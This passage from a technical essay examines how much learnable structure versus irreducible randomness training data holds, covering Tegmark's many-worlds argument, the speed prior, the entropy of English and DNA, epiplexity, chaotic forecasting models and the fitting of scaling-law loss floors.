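The length of the pointer depends partly on a dispute about quantum mechanics. Tegmark (1996) argued in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* that the universe as a whole may have a very short description, even though everything we see in it looks complicated.

Tegmark assumes that the universe began in a simple state and that its wavefunction, the mathematical object describing its quantum state, always follows the same equation. On this view, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the wavefunction, and an observer sees only one branch. Suppose an experimenter measures the spins of $n$ silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down. The wavefunction then contains all $2^n$ lists of results. Describing them all together takes very little information, but describing the one list that a given experimenter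 wrote down usually takes $n$ bits.

Chaos does the same on a larger scale. Gravity amplifies tiny quantum differences in the early universe until Earth is a metre further north in some branches than in others. Observers in every branch see a complicated sky, but the collection of all branches remains as simple to describe as it was at the start.

Tegmark acknowledges that his argument works only if the wave function never collapses. If each measurement selects one outcome, every spin adds a bit to the description of the universe. Ćirković, in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, adds that the branches must stay completely isolated from one another, since correlations between them could hold a great deal of information. He also points out that Tegmark's picture fails if evaporating black holes destroy information, as Stephen Hawking proposed.

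Ćirković's most relevant objection is that physics deals only with the information that observers find in their own branch. This seems right for training data, whether or not it holds in cosmology. Every weather archive and library comes from a single branch, so a model has to learn or store the chance outcomes of that branch, even if the wavefunction is as simple as Tegmark claims.

### Counting running time

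In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which resembles Solomonoff's weighting of programs but favours those that are fast as well as short. It relies on a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, a program of length $l$ gets about $2^{i-l}$ steps, and each phase has half the weight of the one before. A program that needs twice as many steps therefore finishes one phase later, which lowers its weight about as much as an extra bit of length would. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) recommends the speed prior as more practical than Solomonoff's, though it limits the length of the programs to make the calculation finite.

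This penalty is surprisingly small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If simulating the universe up to the present took $10^{120}$ steps, the running time would add only about 400 bits, compared with 160,000 for Hutter's version of the laws. The penalty would be much larger for simulating all of Tegmark's branches. With known methods, the number of steps generally doubles with each extra two-state particle, which adds about one bit per particle. Developers, however, pay for every step, so computing power limits what they can do in practice. *Epiplexity*, the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, accounts for that limit more fully.

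Schmidhuber also used the speed prior to make a prediction about physics. True randomness has no short description, so events that look random, such as the moment when a neutron decays, should come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator. If so, the pointer to an author would not need to include any random outcomes.

No one has found evidence for such a generator, which Schmidhuber attributes to a lack of systematic searches. The prediction conflicts with mainstream quantum physics and is hard to disprove. The second billion binary digits of π also look random, even though a short program can compute them. Schmidhuber admits that gaps in the data could hide a pattern and that nobody can say how long a search would take. Until someone finds the generator, a model has to treat its output as noise.

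### Rules for what instruments record

A barometer responds to the average effect of an enormous number of molecules, and a weather model works with averages over cells many kilometres wide. The short physical laws that govern the fine detail don't hold exactly for these averages.

If the air in half of a cell moves at 10 metres per second and the rest is still, the average speed is 5 metres per second, the same as if all the air moved at 5. But energy depends on the square of the speed, and the average square is 50 in the first case and 25 in the second. A rule that works only with averages needs an extra formula to estimate what they leave out. ECMWF's forecasting model uses tuned formulas of this kind for clouds and gusts, which is one reason its code is far longer than the equations of motion.

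Averaging can shorten a rule as well. The pressure of a gas in a sealed container depends almost entirely on its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas, so it can be predicted without knowing where the molecules are. The length of the physical laws therefore doesn't determine how long the rule for a particular instrument will be.

Hutter's formula for theories that involve chance gives a practical way to compare records. The length of a full description is

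$$\text{Length}(Q)+\text{Length}(S)+\big|\log_2 P(o)\big|$$

where $Q$ is the theory of the world, $S$ is the program for what the observer sees, and $P(o)$ is the probability that $Q$ and $S$ together give to the actual record $o$. The first two terms are the rule, and the last is the residue, the bits that the rule fails to predict. A simpler theory can require a longer observer program. Placing the Sun at the centre simplifies the orbits, but an astronomer then has to convert the planets' positions to the view from Earth. Likewise, a rule for satellite data has to describe the atmosphere and also how the satellite responds to it.

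### English and DNA

Genomes show most clearly that simple rules can produce data that takes a long description. In evolution, organisms copy their DNA with occasional errors, and some of the altered copies spread. Those basic rules are easy to state, but a genome stores the results of billions of years of such accidents. About 8% of the human genome consists of remnants of viruses that infected our ancestors, and nobody could deduce from a theory of mutation which viruses those were or where their DNA ended up.

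DNA has four letters, so it can carry at most 2 bits per letter. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) compressed the complete human genome to about 539 megabytes, or 1.4 bits per letter. *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026) reports 1.56 bits per byte for a much faster compressor, but that count includes headers, line breaks and the difference between capital and small letters. Both results are upper limits on the entropy, the lowest average number of bits per letter that any predictor could reach.

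English has an upper limit of 4.75 bits per character if we count 26 letters and the space. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter in 1978 and got 1.25 to 1.35, as *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) recounts. Newer estimates rely on computers:

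- Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, on 925 stories from the web forum Reddit. Its loss was 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.
- *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives 0.77 bits for books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, after removing punctuation and digits and putting everything in lower case. The method uses no language model, but it ignores rare strings, so the result isn't a strict upper limit.
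- Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the cost per character of web text was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context. Shannon had expected it to level off at around 100. Poetry cost more and did seem to level off.

English prose is about 80% redundant and human DNA about 30%, so the DNA is less predictable. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the English figure comes from Llama, which had already learned from trillions of tokens, while the DNA compressor started from nothing. But an older method that looked only for repeated strings in a million characters by one author gave 1.77 bits per character, a redundancy of over 60%.

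A DNA compressor does far better when it has a reference genome. Szewczyk and Rahmann compressed the assembled genomes of two other people to 35.6 megabytes in total, or about 0.05 bits per letter. Human genomes share most of their chance details, so most of the data needed to describe them goes into the first genome. A genome model can likewise reach a low loss on human DNA by memorising these shared details, without learning general rules about how genomes work.

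### A million bits from three sources

Consider three records of a million bits each.

The first example comes from a simple chaotic rule. Starting with a number between 0 and 1, each step outputs 1 if the number is at least one half and 0 otherwise, then doubles the number and drops any whole-number part. The rule is chaotic because doubling the number also doubles any small difference between starting numbers. The output is just the starting number in binary, and it looks like coin tosses whether that number is π − 3 or one picked at random. For π − 3, a program of perhaps 1,000 bits prints the whole record, but for a number picked at random, the description has to include its first million binary digits.

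The second record contains 100,000 readings from a thermometer, taken once a minute and stored at 10 bits each in steps of 0.01°C. The room follows a smooth daily cycle, and the thermometer adds random errors with a typical size of 0.04°C. The program must specify the shape of the curve and a few fitted numbers. According to Hutter, each fitted number needs about half of $\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ observations, which is about 8 bits here. The whole rule takes about 1,000 bits, and encoding the errors takes another 4.05 bits per reading.

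The third is 125,000 characters of English prose, stored at 8 bits each. A small compressor can reduce it to about 2 bits per character. Llama-3.3-70B would reduce it to about 1, but the model itself consists of 70 billion 16-bit numbers.

| Record of 1,000,000 bits | Rule (bits) | Residue (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic rule started from π − 3 | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Chaotic rule started from a random number | under 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
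| Noisy thermometer | about 1,000 | about 405,000 |
| English prose, small compressor | tens of thousands | about 250,000 |
| English prose, Llama-3.3-70B | about 1.1 trillion | about 125,000 |

English has the longest rule, which fits the idea that authors are complicated, although a much smaller program than Llama might work as well. But English also has less residue than the thermometer data. With the small compressor, the prose has a lower total too, at about 300,000 bits against 406,000 for the thermometer. These totals depend on how precisely people record the data. Storing one more decimal of each temperature would add about 3.3 bits of noise per reading and leave the rule almost unchanged.

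The error bound limits only how much an ideal predictor loses while it learns the source's rule, and on that measure the thermometer is far easier than the prose. The bound doesn't reduce the residue, which remains however long the training lasts.

A long rule also makes up a smaller share of the total description when many records share it. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.7 bits each, the tokens would take up about 55 trillion bits, so the model's own 1.1 trillion bits would add only 2%. The thermometer's rule is so short that a few days of readings are enough to fit it. Each later reading adds about four bits of noise and almost nothing to learn.

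## What a learner with limited computing power can extract

Static on an untuned television gives a model even less to learn than the thermometer readings do. Its entropy is about the maximum possible for a picture, and its shortest description is about as long as the recording. Yet a model trained on it for years would predict the next frame no better than it did on the first day.

Low complexity is just as poor a guide. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program that searched every continuation would play perfectly if it could run long enough. Perfect chess therefore contains very little information by Kolmogorov's measure. But DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from the rules and played against itself, needed networks with tens of millions of parameters to reach superhuman strength. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that both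 classical measures fail because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose an alternative called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

### Structure and randomness under a time limit

Like the comparison of the thermometer with English prose, epiplexity splits a description into a rule and a residue. The difference is that it considers only rules that a computer can run within a time limit $T$:

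$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P^*(X)\big]$$

Here $X$ is a whole dataset, and $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that can within the limit both generate such datasets and calculate their probabilities. $|P|$ is a program's length in bits, and $P^*$ is the program that gives the shortest total description. Its length, $S_T$, is the epiplexity. $H_T$, the number of bits still needed to encode the data, is the time-bounded entropy.

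Suppose a 1,000-bit program encodes some data at 0.9 bits per symbol, while a 50,000-bit program encodes it at 0.8. Epiplexity is the length of the program that gives the smaller total, counting both the program and the encoded data. For 100,000 symbols, the short program gives a total of 91,000 bits and the long one 130,000, so the epiplexity is 1,000 bits. For a million symbols, the totals are 901,000 and 850,000 bits, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. If the long program is too slow to run within the learner's computing limit, the epiplexity stays at 1,000 bits, and the pattern that only the long program captures counts as randomness.

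Pseudorandom generators show how much a limit on computing power matters. A generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is only 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is barely more than the combined length of the seed and a short program. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient learner can tell the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, in that case, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero.

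The paper proves much less about data with high epiplexity. Its theorem shows only that for some datasets, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the dataset's size, which guarantees only a tiny amount of structure. The argument that real data contains far more relies on measurements.

### Estimating epiplexity from training

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's stored parameters would exaggerate what it has learned, because a barely trained large network takes up as much space as a fully trained one, so they instead estimate how many bits it would take to reproduce the training.

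Prequential coding needs only an ordinary training run. The model encodes each new piece of data before learning from it. Anyone with the same starting network can decode that piece, repeat the training step and carry on, which eventually yields both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the cost of encoding the same data with the finished network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

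$$|P_{\text{preq}}|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\big(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i)-\log_2 1/P_M(Z_i)\big)$$

$Z_i$ is the data at step $i$, $P_i$ is the model just before it learns from that data, and $P_M$ is the final model. On a graph of the loss, the formula gives the area under the curve and above the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. If it falls steadily from 5 to 3 over the first 1,000 tokens and then stays there, the area is only 1,000 bits. For static, the curve is flat, so the area is zero.

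This method is approximate. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result isn't itself a bound, and a program of that length might not run within the time limit.

Requential coding is more rigorous. A teacher model trains on the real data, and a student model trains on samples that the teacher generates. Someone who already has the current student needs few extra bits to reconstruct the next sample if the two models make similar predictions. The cost is roughly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The total is

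$$|P_{\text{req}}|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\text{KL}\big(P_i^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_i^{\text{student}}\big)$$

Requential coding typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as prequential coding. The prequential estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order. Both estimates depend on the type of network and how well the researchers tuned it.

### Gliders from an eight-bit rule

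An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given its starting state, under three different rules.

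- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the pattern has simply moved 48 cells to the right. The models learned this quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random. The models made no progress, which means high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.
- Under rule 54, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the three cells is 1, or if both neighbours are 1 and the cell itself is 0. The loss kept falling slowly as training went on, and epiplexity was high.

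Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that keep their shape as they travel along the row. If a glider moves one cell per step, a model that detects it can predict that it will be 40 cells further along after 40 steps, without computing the 39 rows in between. The model also needs a way to predict what happens when gliders collide. Gliders, their speeds and the results of their collisions all follow from the eight-bit rule, but they aren't stated in it. A catalogue of them takes many more bits than the rule but saves a great deal of computation.

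A second experiment tested this trade-off by having models predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some models had to answer directly, while others first wrote out the row at every fourth step. With little computing power, the direct models gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose at first as computing power increased. Past a certain point, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the epiplexity of the best description dropped sharply. They had probably learned to apply the rule itself and no longer needed the catalogue. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from description lengths and not from finding gliders inside the networks.

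The drop in structure found as computing power grows is probably unusual. No learner could have enough computing power to reproduce natural data by simulating the laws of physics, so Finzi and colleagues expect more computing power to reveal more structure in such data.

Models can also learn structure from a system whose exact course they can't predict. The Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection with three variables, are chaotic, but over time their state traces out a butterfly shape. Finzi and colleagues gave a language model the starting state, at 10 bits per variable, and had it predict the state at a later time, when chaos had erased about 43 bits of information about the start. Knowing the starting state barely changed the model's loss. The model still learned roughly how often the system visits each part of the butterfly, which is hard to read off the equations.

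A model may also need more structure than the process that made its data when some information is hidden from it. In one test, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the probability of each symbol after each other one. The program only looked up probabilities, but a model that saw part of the table also had to learn how to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was higher in this case than when the model saw all or none of the table. Instruments usually record only part of a physical system, so models that predict their readings may need similar methods of inference.

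### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. A token was one character of text or chess notation, or one pixel. They trained models with up to 160 million parameters and allowed $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, a small budget even for academic research. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, from a collection called CIFAR-5M. The researchers converted them to greyscale and fed them to the model row by row.

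By the requential estimate, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it, mostly the exact shade of each pixel, was effectively random to the models. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of its total information.

For a larger comparison, they relied on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to show how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The text formula dates from 2022 and those for images and video from 2020. With unlimited computing power, the prequential estimate for a dataset of $D$ tokens becomes

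$$S_\infty=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{1-\beta}$$

where $D_0$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and a smaller $\beta$ means that the loss falls more slowly as data is added. The formula gives nats, which the table converts to bits for a trillion tokens of each kind. "Codes" means that a separate network first replaced patches of the picture with entries from a fixed list, which discards fine detail.

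| Data | $\beta$ | Epiplexity (billion bits) | Share of all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 90 | 3.3% |
| Images, 32 × 32 codes | 0.560 | 14 | 0.3% |
| Images, 16 × 16 codes | 0.441 | 14 | 0.2% |
| Video, 16 × 16 × 16 codes | 0.718 | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 5.0 | 0.15% |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.820 | 3.1 | 0.08% |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.566 | 1.3 | 0.03% |

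Finzi and colleagues calculated that a limit of $10^{25}$ operations, about what it took to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, lowers the text figure by only about 12%.

Text has a large lead, but the exact ratios are unreliable. A text token here covers several characters while a pixel token covers a single value, so a trillion of each represent different amounts of raw data. The fitted $\beta$ also rises from 0.57 to 0.82 and then falls to 0.40 as the pixel images get larger, which suggests that the fits are unstable. Replacing pixels with codes roughly triples or quadruples the epiplexity of images with the same number of positions, so the result also depends heavily on data preparation.

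The small-image experiment shows that a dataset can hold an enormous number of bits and still offer a small model little to learn. It can't show how much a model could learn from video, because a single grey picture of 1,024 pixels contains no motion, and at that size many objects are just a few blurred patches. The video row in the table includes motion, but it extrapolates from old experiments on coarse, short clips. *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), a white paper, suggests that some visual abilities might need 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much computation and data processing as language pretraining. These figures are opinion rather than measurement, but if they are right, a comparison at equal computing power would count much of the structure in video as noise.

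Neither comparison includes weather records, genomes or any other scientific measurements. Guesses about their epiplexity would be unreliable, since two of the three cellular automaton rules produced almost none and the third produced a lot, though all three rules were the same length.

### Does higher epiplexity mean better transfer?

Structure learned from one dataset is most valuable if a model can reuse it elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues tested this by training models on the same chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final board, which a model can work out by following the moves. The other put the final board first, so the model had to infer how the game had reached it. The second format gave a higher loss and, with enough computing power, higher epiplexity.

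They then gave both models 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The models were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the one trained with the board first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Shannon entropy can't explain this difference, because it is the same whichever part comes first. Finzi and colleagues stress, however, that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not whether that structure suits a particular task.

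In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the link between epiplexity and transfer "largely untested". They trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text, such as computer code and medical papers, and tested all five on seven language tasks. The correlation between epiplexity and average accuracy was 0.88, but with only five data points this is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

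They also built a system that chooses training text by its predicted gain in epiplexity. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen text averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best existing selection method and 42.2% without selection. For a model a tenth of that size, the lead over the existing method was 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

A third experiment used epiplexity to guide a model that wrote synthetic training text. A second model trained on this text improved from 73.9 to 76.7 on a set of language tasks, but text from an unguided generator raised the score to 76.0. Two of the researchers, Qiu and Wilson, also worked on the original paper, so these results are not independent confirmation. All the data and tasks involved language, so the results don't show whether epiplexity can predict what a model would carry over from video or instrument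 readings to another field.

*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) proposes a narrower measure for financial markets. It counts only the structure that improves predictions of a chosen target, such as next month's losses, and subtracts the length of the model needed to find that structure. The work is theoretical, but the approach would also suit weather and genome models, because their developers usually know what they want to predict.

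## The loss that noise and chaos leave behind

The scaling laws that Finzi and colleagues used to compare text with images also include an estimate of the irreducible loss, which is often high in physical records. The thermometer readings described earlier follow a very short rule, but each one takes about four bits to encode. How much the irreducible loss limits a model depends on what causes it and whether anyone can tell how high it is.

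### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose that outcomes occur with true probabilities $P(x)$ and that a model gives them probabilities $Q(x)$. Since $1/Q$ equals $1/P$ times $P/Q$, the model's average cost splits into two parts:

$$L=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)}=\underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}}_{H(P)}+\underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{D_{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The second is the KL divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative. This follows from the inequality $\log_2 z\le(z-1)/\ln 2$, which holds for every positive $z$. Putting $z=Q/P$ and averaging over $P$ gives $-D_{KL}\le(\sum Q-\sum P)/\ln 2$. The right-hand side is at most zero because the probabilities in $P$ add up to 1 and those in $Q$ add up to at most 1. The loss is therefore lowest when $Q$ equals $P$. For the biased coin, the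 irreducible 0.469 bits per toss are the entropy, and the fair-coin model's other 0.531 bits are the divergence.

When a model predicts from an input, the first part becomes the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the input and the true probabilities. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with that input. Measurement noise, chaos and unrecorded variables all raise the conditional entropy, but each needs a different remedy.

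### Noisy readings

Let $z$ be the true temperature and $y=z+e$ the reading, where the noise $e$ averages zero, has variance $s^2$ and is unrelated to both the temperature and the forecast $f$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(z-f)^2\big]+s^2$$

because the cross term, $2\,\mathbb{E}[(z-f)e]$, averages out to zero. Even a perfect forecast of the true temperature has an average squared error of $s^2$ when someone checks it against the readings.

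Noise can hide progress. If a thermometer's typical error is 0.5 degrees, a model whose forecasts are typically 0.3 degrees from the truth will appear to be off by 0.58, and one that is off by only 0.1 will appear to be off by 0.51. The second model is three times as accurate, but its measured error is only about an eighth lower.

Noise in the training readings does less harm because it averages out over many similar situations, so a model can end up more accurate than the instrument it learned from. A constant fault is worse. If every thermometer reads one degree too high, the model learns to forecast one degree too high, and the error doesn't show up in the loss.

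### One bit per step

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows until the forecast is useless, even if the forecaster knows the rule exactly and nothing happens at random. The logistic map, a standard example, repeatedly replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$. Starting from 0.3, the first few values are 0.84, 0.538 and 0.994. If a second path starts from 0.3000027, the two are still close after 10 steps, at 0.0434 and 0.0422, but after 19 steps they are at 0.379 and 0.595.

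If we write $x=\sin^2(\pi\theta)$, the double-angle formula gives $4x(1-x)=\sin^2(2\pi\theta)$. Each step therefore doubles $\theta$ and drops any whole-number part, which is the chaotic rule from the comparison of million-bit records. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the leading digit drops out and a digit that was too small to measure becomes measurable. Someone who knows the first 20 binary digits of $\theta$ knows one fewer after each step, so the forecast lasts about 20 steps.

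Suppose a model has to predict $\theta$ to 8 binary digits from that 20-digit measurement. Its lowest possible loss is zero for forecasts of up to 12 steps, then rises by one bit per step until it reaches 8 bits at step 20, where the model can do no better than guess. Even a model that has seen every earlier 8-digit reading has a minimum loss of one bit on the next one, because each reading ends in a digit that no earlier reading contained.

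In most chaotic systems, a small error $\delta_0$ grows roughly as $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches a tolerance $\Delta$, it lasts for about

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The quantity $1/\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov time. For the logistic map, errors grow at an average rate of $\lambda = \ln 2$ per step, but they shrink when $x$ is near one half and roughly quadruple when it is near 0 or 1. The forecast length grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so going from 20 steps to 40 takes a measurement a million times as precise. The formula uses a single typical growth rate, but in the atmosphere errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms.

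Two theorems connect the growth of errors with the length of descriptions. For a broad class of smooth systems, Pesin's identity, from the 1970s, equates the rate at which a system produces new information with the sum of its positive Lyapunov exponents. The sum includes only the directions in which errors grow, not those in which they shrink. The logistic map has one exponent, $\ln 2$, so it produces one bit per step. Brudno's theorem, from the early 1980s, shows that for almost every starting point, the shortest program that prints a long record of the system's path needs the same number of bits per step, so even an ideal predictor given the rule can't compress the record further. The exceptions include starting points with short descriptions, such as $\theta=\pi-3$.

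### Variables that nobody recorded

Suppose a model receives only the temperature of a room, and people open or close the window at random. The temperature falls over the next minute if the window is open and rises if it is shut, and each is equally likely. The minimum loss for predicting the direction is then one bit per minute. A sensor on the window would reduce that loss to zero. In general, recording a new variable lowers the minimum loss by the amount of information it adds to what the model already receives.

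Past readings can sometimes stand in for a missing variable. According to Takens' theorem, a long enough series of readings of one variable usually suffices to reconstruct the state of a whole deterministic system, provided the readings are free of noise. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, found signs of this in Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model that had not been trained on such systems. They had it forecast each variable of the Lorenz equations without data on the others. Its separate forecasts of two of the variables still had the same sign most of the time, as those variables do in the real system.

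Missing variables still reduced accuracy. In tests on many chaotic systems, Zhang and Gilpin found that conventional models made smaller errors and stayed accurate for longer when they received all of a system's variables together. Even a complete record of the room's past temperatures cannot show that someone is about to open a window.

A loss curve doesn't show what is keeping the loss high. *Predict before you train* (Uslu, Nachman and Ré, 2026) trained models on about a billion jets, sprays of particles from collisions, mostly to identify the process that produced each jet. The loss fell very slowly as the number of jets grew. The paper lists noisy signals, redundant examples, ambiguous labels and truly random radiation as possible reasons, but the curve fitted to the losses can't distinguish between them.

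### Statistics that outlast the path

The long-run behaviour of the logistic map remains predictable even after its path no longer is. The map spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third above 0.75 and a third in between. A model that has learned these frequencies needs 1.92 bits to encode which quarter of the range a distant value falls in, compared with 2 bits for a model that treats the quarters as equally likely. The difference is only 0.08 bits, but at long range these frequencies are all a model can learn, just as the climate is the only guide to the weather on a distant day.

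Chronos kept some of these statistics even after its forecasts diverged from the true path. Zhang and Gilpin tested it on 135 simulated chaotic systems, with 20 starting points each. It received 512 readings, covering about 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next 300. The larger versions stayed within the error limit for up to about one Lyapunov time and beat four of the five kinds of model trained separately on each system. After that, their forecasts no longer followed the true path but still traced much the same attractor, the set of states that a system keeps returning to.

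Part of the explanation is that Chronos tends to find an earlier stretch of its input that resembles the latest readings and copy what followed it. Zhang and Gilpin call this context parroting. It reproduces the long-run statistics because the copied stretch came from the real system, and it works less well when the system is changing.

In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a forecaster of the same name on about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, made by altering and combining the equations of 129 known ones. They tested it on about 9,300 others. One measure was the divergence between how often the forecast and the true system visited each region of the attractor, with zero meaning a perfect match. Panda's average divergence was 3.93 over 512 steps and 6.39 over 3,584. A version of Chronos trained on the same systems was worse over the shorter period, at 4.72, but better over the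 longer one, at 6.05. Panda did better at reproducing the systems' oscillation frequencies, with an average error of 0.25 over 512 steps and 0.26 over 3,584.

Systems vary widely around these averages, and Panda's forecasts eventually flatten out towards the mean. Lai and colleagues report that most models of this type do the same if they are trained on short-term error. Chronos avoids the problem because it is trained on cross-entropy and, at long range, repeats patterns from its input. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports that, on a simulated food chain, Panda predicted several cycles accurately but could then drift to a constant value, and it failed to reproduce the attractor. Models can learn long-run statistics, but a model trained to predict the next few steps won't necessarily learn them.

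Training on more varied systems also reduced error. Lai and colleagues kept the total number of data points fixed while varying the number of systems from about 156 to 20,000, and error on unfamiliar systems fell steadily as that number rose. More paths through the same system keep refining the estimate of how often it visits each region, but eventually they add nothing new about its overall shape.

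### The floors that OpenAI fitted in 2020

The true probabilities of a simulated system are easy to work out, but nobody has them for photographs or prose. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tried to estimate the entropy of such data by extrapolation. They trained models of many sizes at OpenAI and fitted the formula

$$L(x)=L_\infty+\Big(\frac{x_0}{x}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

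where $x$ is the number of parameters or the amount of computing power. As $x$ grows, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving the floor $L_\infty$. Henighan and colleagues took the floor as an estimate of the data's entropy and the shrinking term as the model's divergence. This is valid only if an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly.

The fitted loss floor was 3.12 nats per token for images 8 pixels a side, 2.64 for 16 pixels and 2.20 for 32. For video that another network had first converted into codes, the floor was 1.01 when fitted against model size and 0.95 when fitted against computing power. Language had no usable estimate because the loss of the largest models available, including GPT-3, was still falling without a clear bend.

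A token is a different thing in each case, so these figures do not show that larger images are more predictable or that video is the most predictable of all. The table's figures per image come from the fits against computing power, so they differ slightly from the floor per token multiplied by the number of tokens.

| Images | Tokens per image | Floor per token (nats) | Floor per image (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
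| 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 3.12 | 602 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 2.64 | 2,026 |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.20 | 6,806 |
| 64 × 64 pixels, as 16 × 16 codes | 256 | 3.99 | 1,047 |
| 64 × 64 pixels, as 32 × 32 codes | 1,024 | 3.07 | 3,246 |

The loss floor per token is about 30% lower for the largest pixel images than for the smallest, while the floor per image is eleven times as high. Neighbouring pixels are more alike at higher resolution, so each one is easier to predict, but there are many more of them.

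The last two rows describe the same 64 × 64 pictures, yet one floor is three times the other. Each floor estimates the entropy of the codes, not of the picture, and the smaller set of codes discards more detail. A lossless recoding leaves the total entropy unchanged but can change the floor per token. Storing more decimals of an instrument reading also raises the floor, as in the thermometer example. A lower floor for air pressure than for English would therefore not prove that air pressure is simpler.

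### Why a fitted floor is hard to trust

The floor is hard to estimate even for a single dataset in a single encoding. Suppose the true loss is $2x^{-0.05}$, which has no floor, and a researcher measures it as $x$ increases from 1 to 1,000. The loss falls from 2 to 1.416. The formula $0.5+1.5x^{-0.0714}$ has a floor of 0.5, yet it stays within 0.7% of the true curve over that range. Small differences between training runs could easily hide the gap between the two curves.

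The jet models show that a formula can predict the loss of larger models accurately and still leave the floor very uncertain. Uslu and colleagues fitted the standard formula to 136 small training runs and then predicted the loss of five larger models, which used up to 113 times as much computing power as any run in the fit. Every prediction was within 1%. But the formula fitted almost equally well with the floor set anywhere from 0 to about 0.2, when the losses themselves were between 0.76 and 0.79.

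The assumed shape of the curve can matter even more. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) showed that many scaling curves change slope. A formula that allows for such breaks gave the best extrapolations on 69% of the image classification tasks tested and 75% of the language tasks. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits both kinds of formula to the same language-model runs, and the estimated floor is 1.042 with a single slope and 0.106 with a break.

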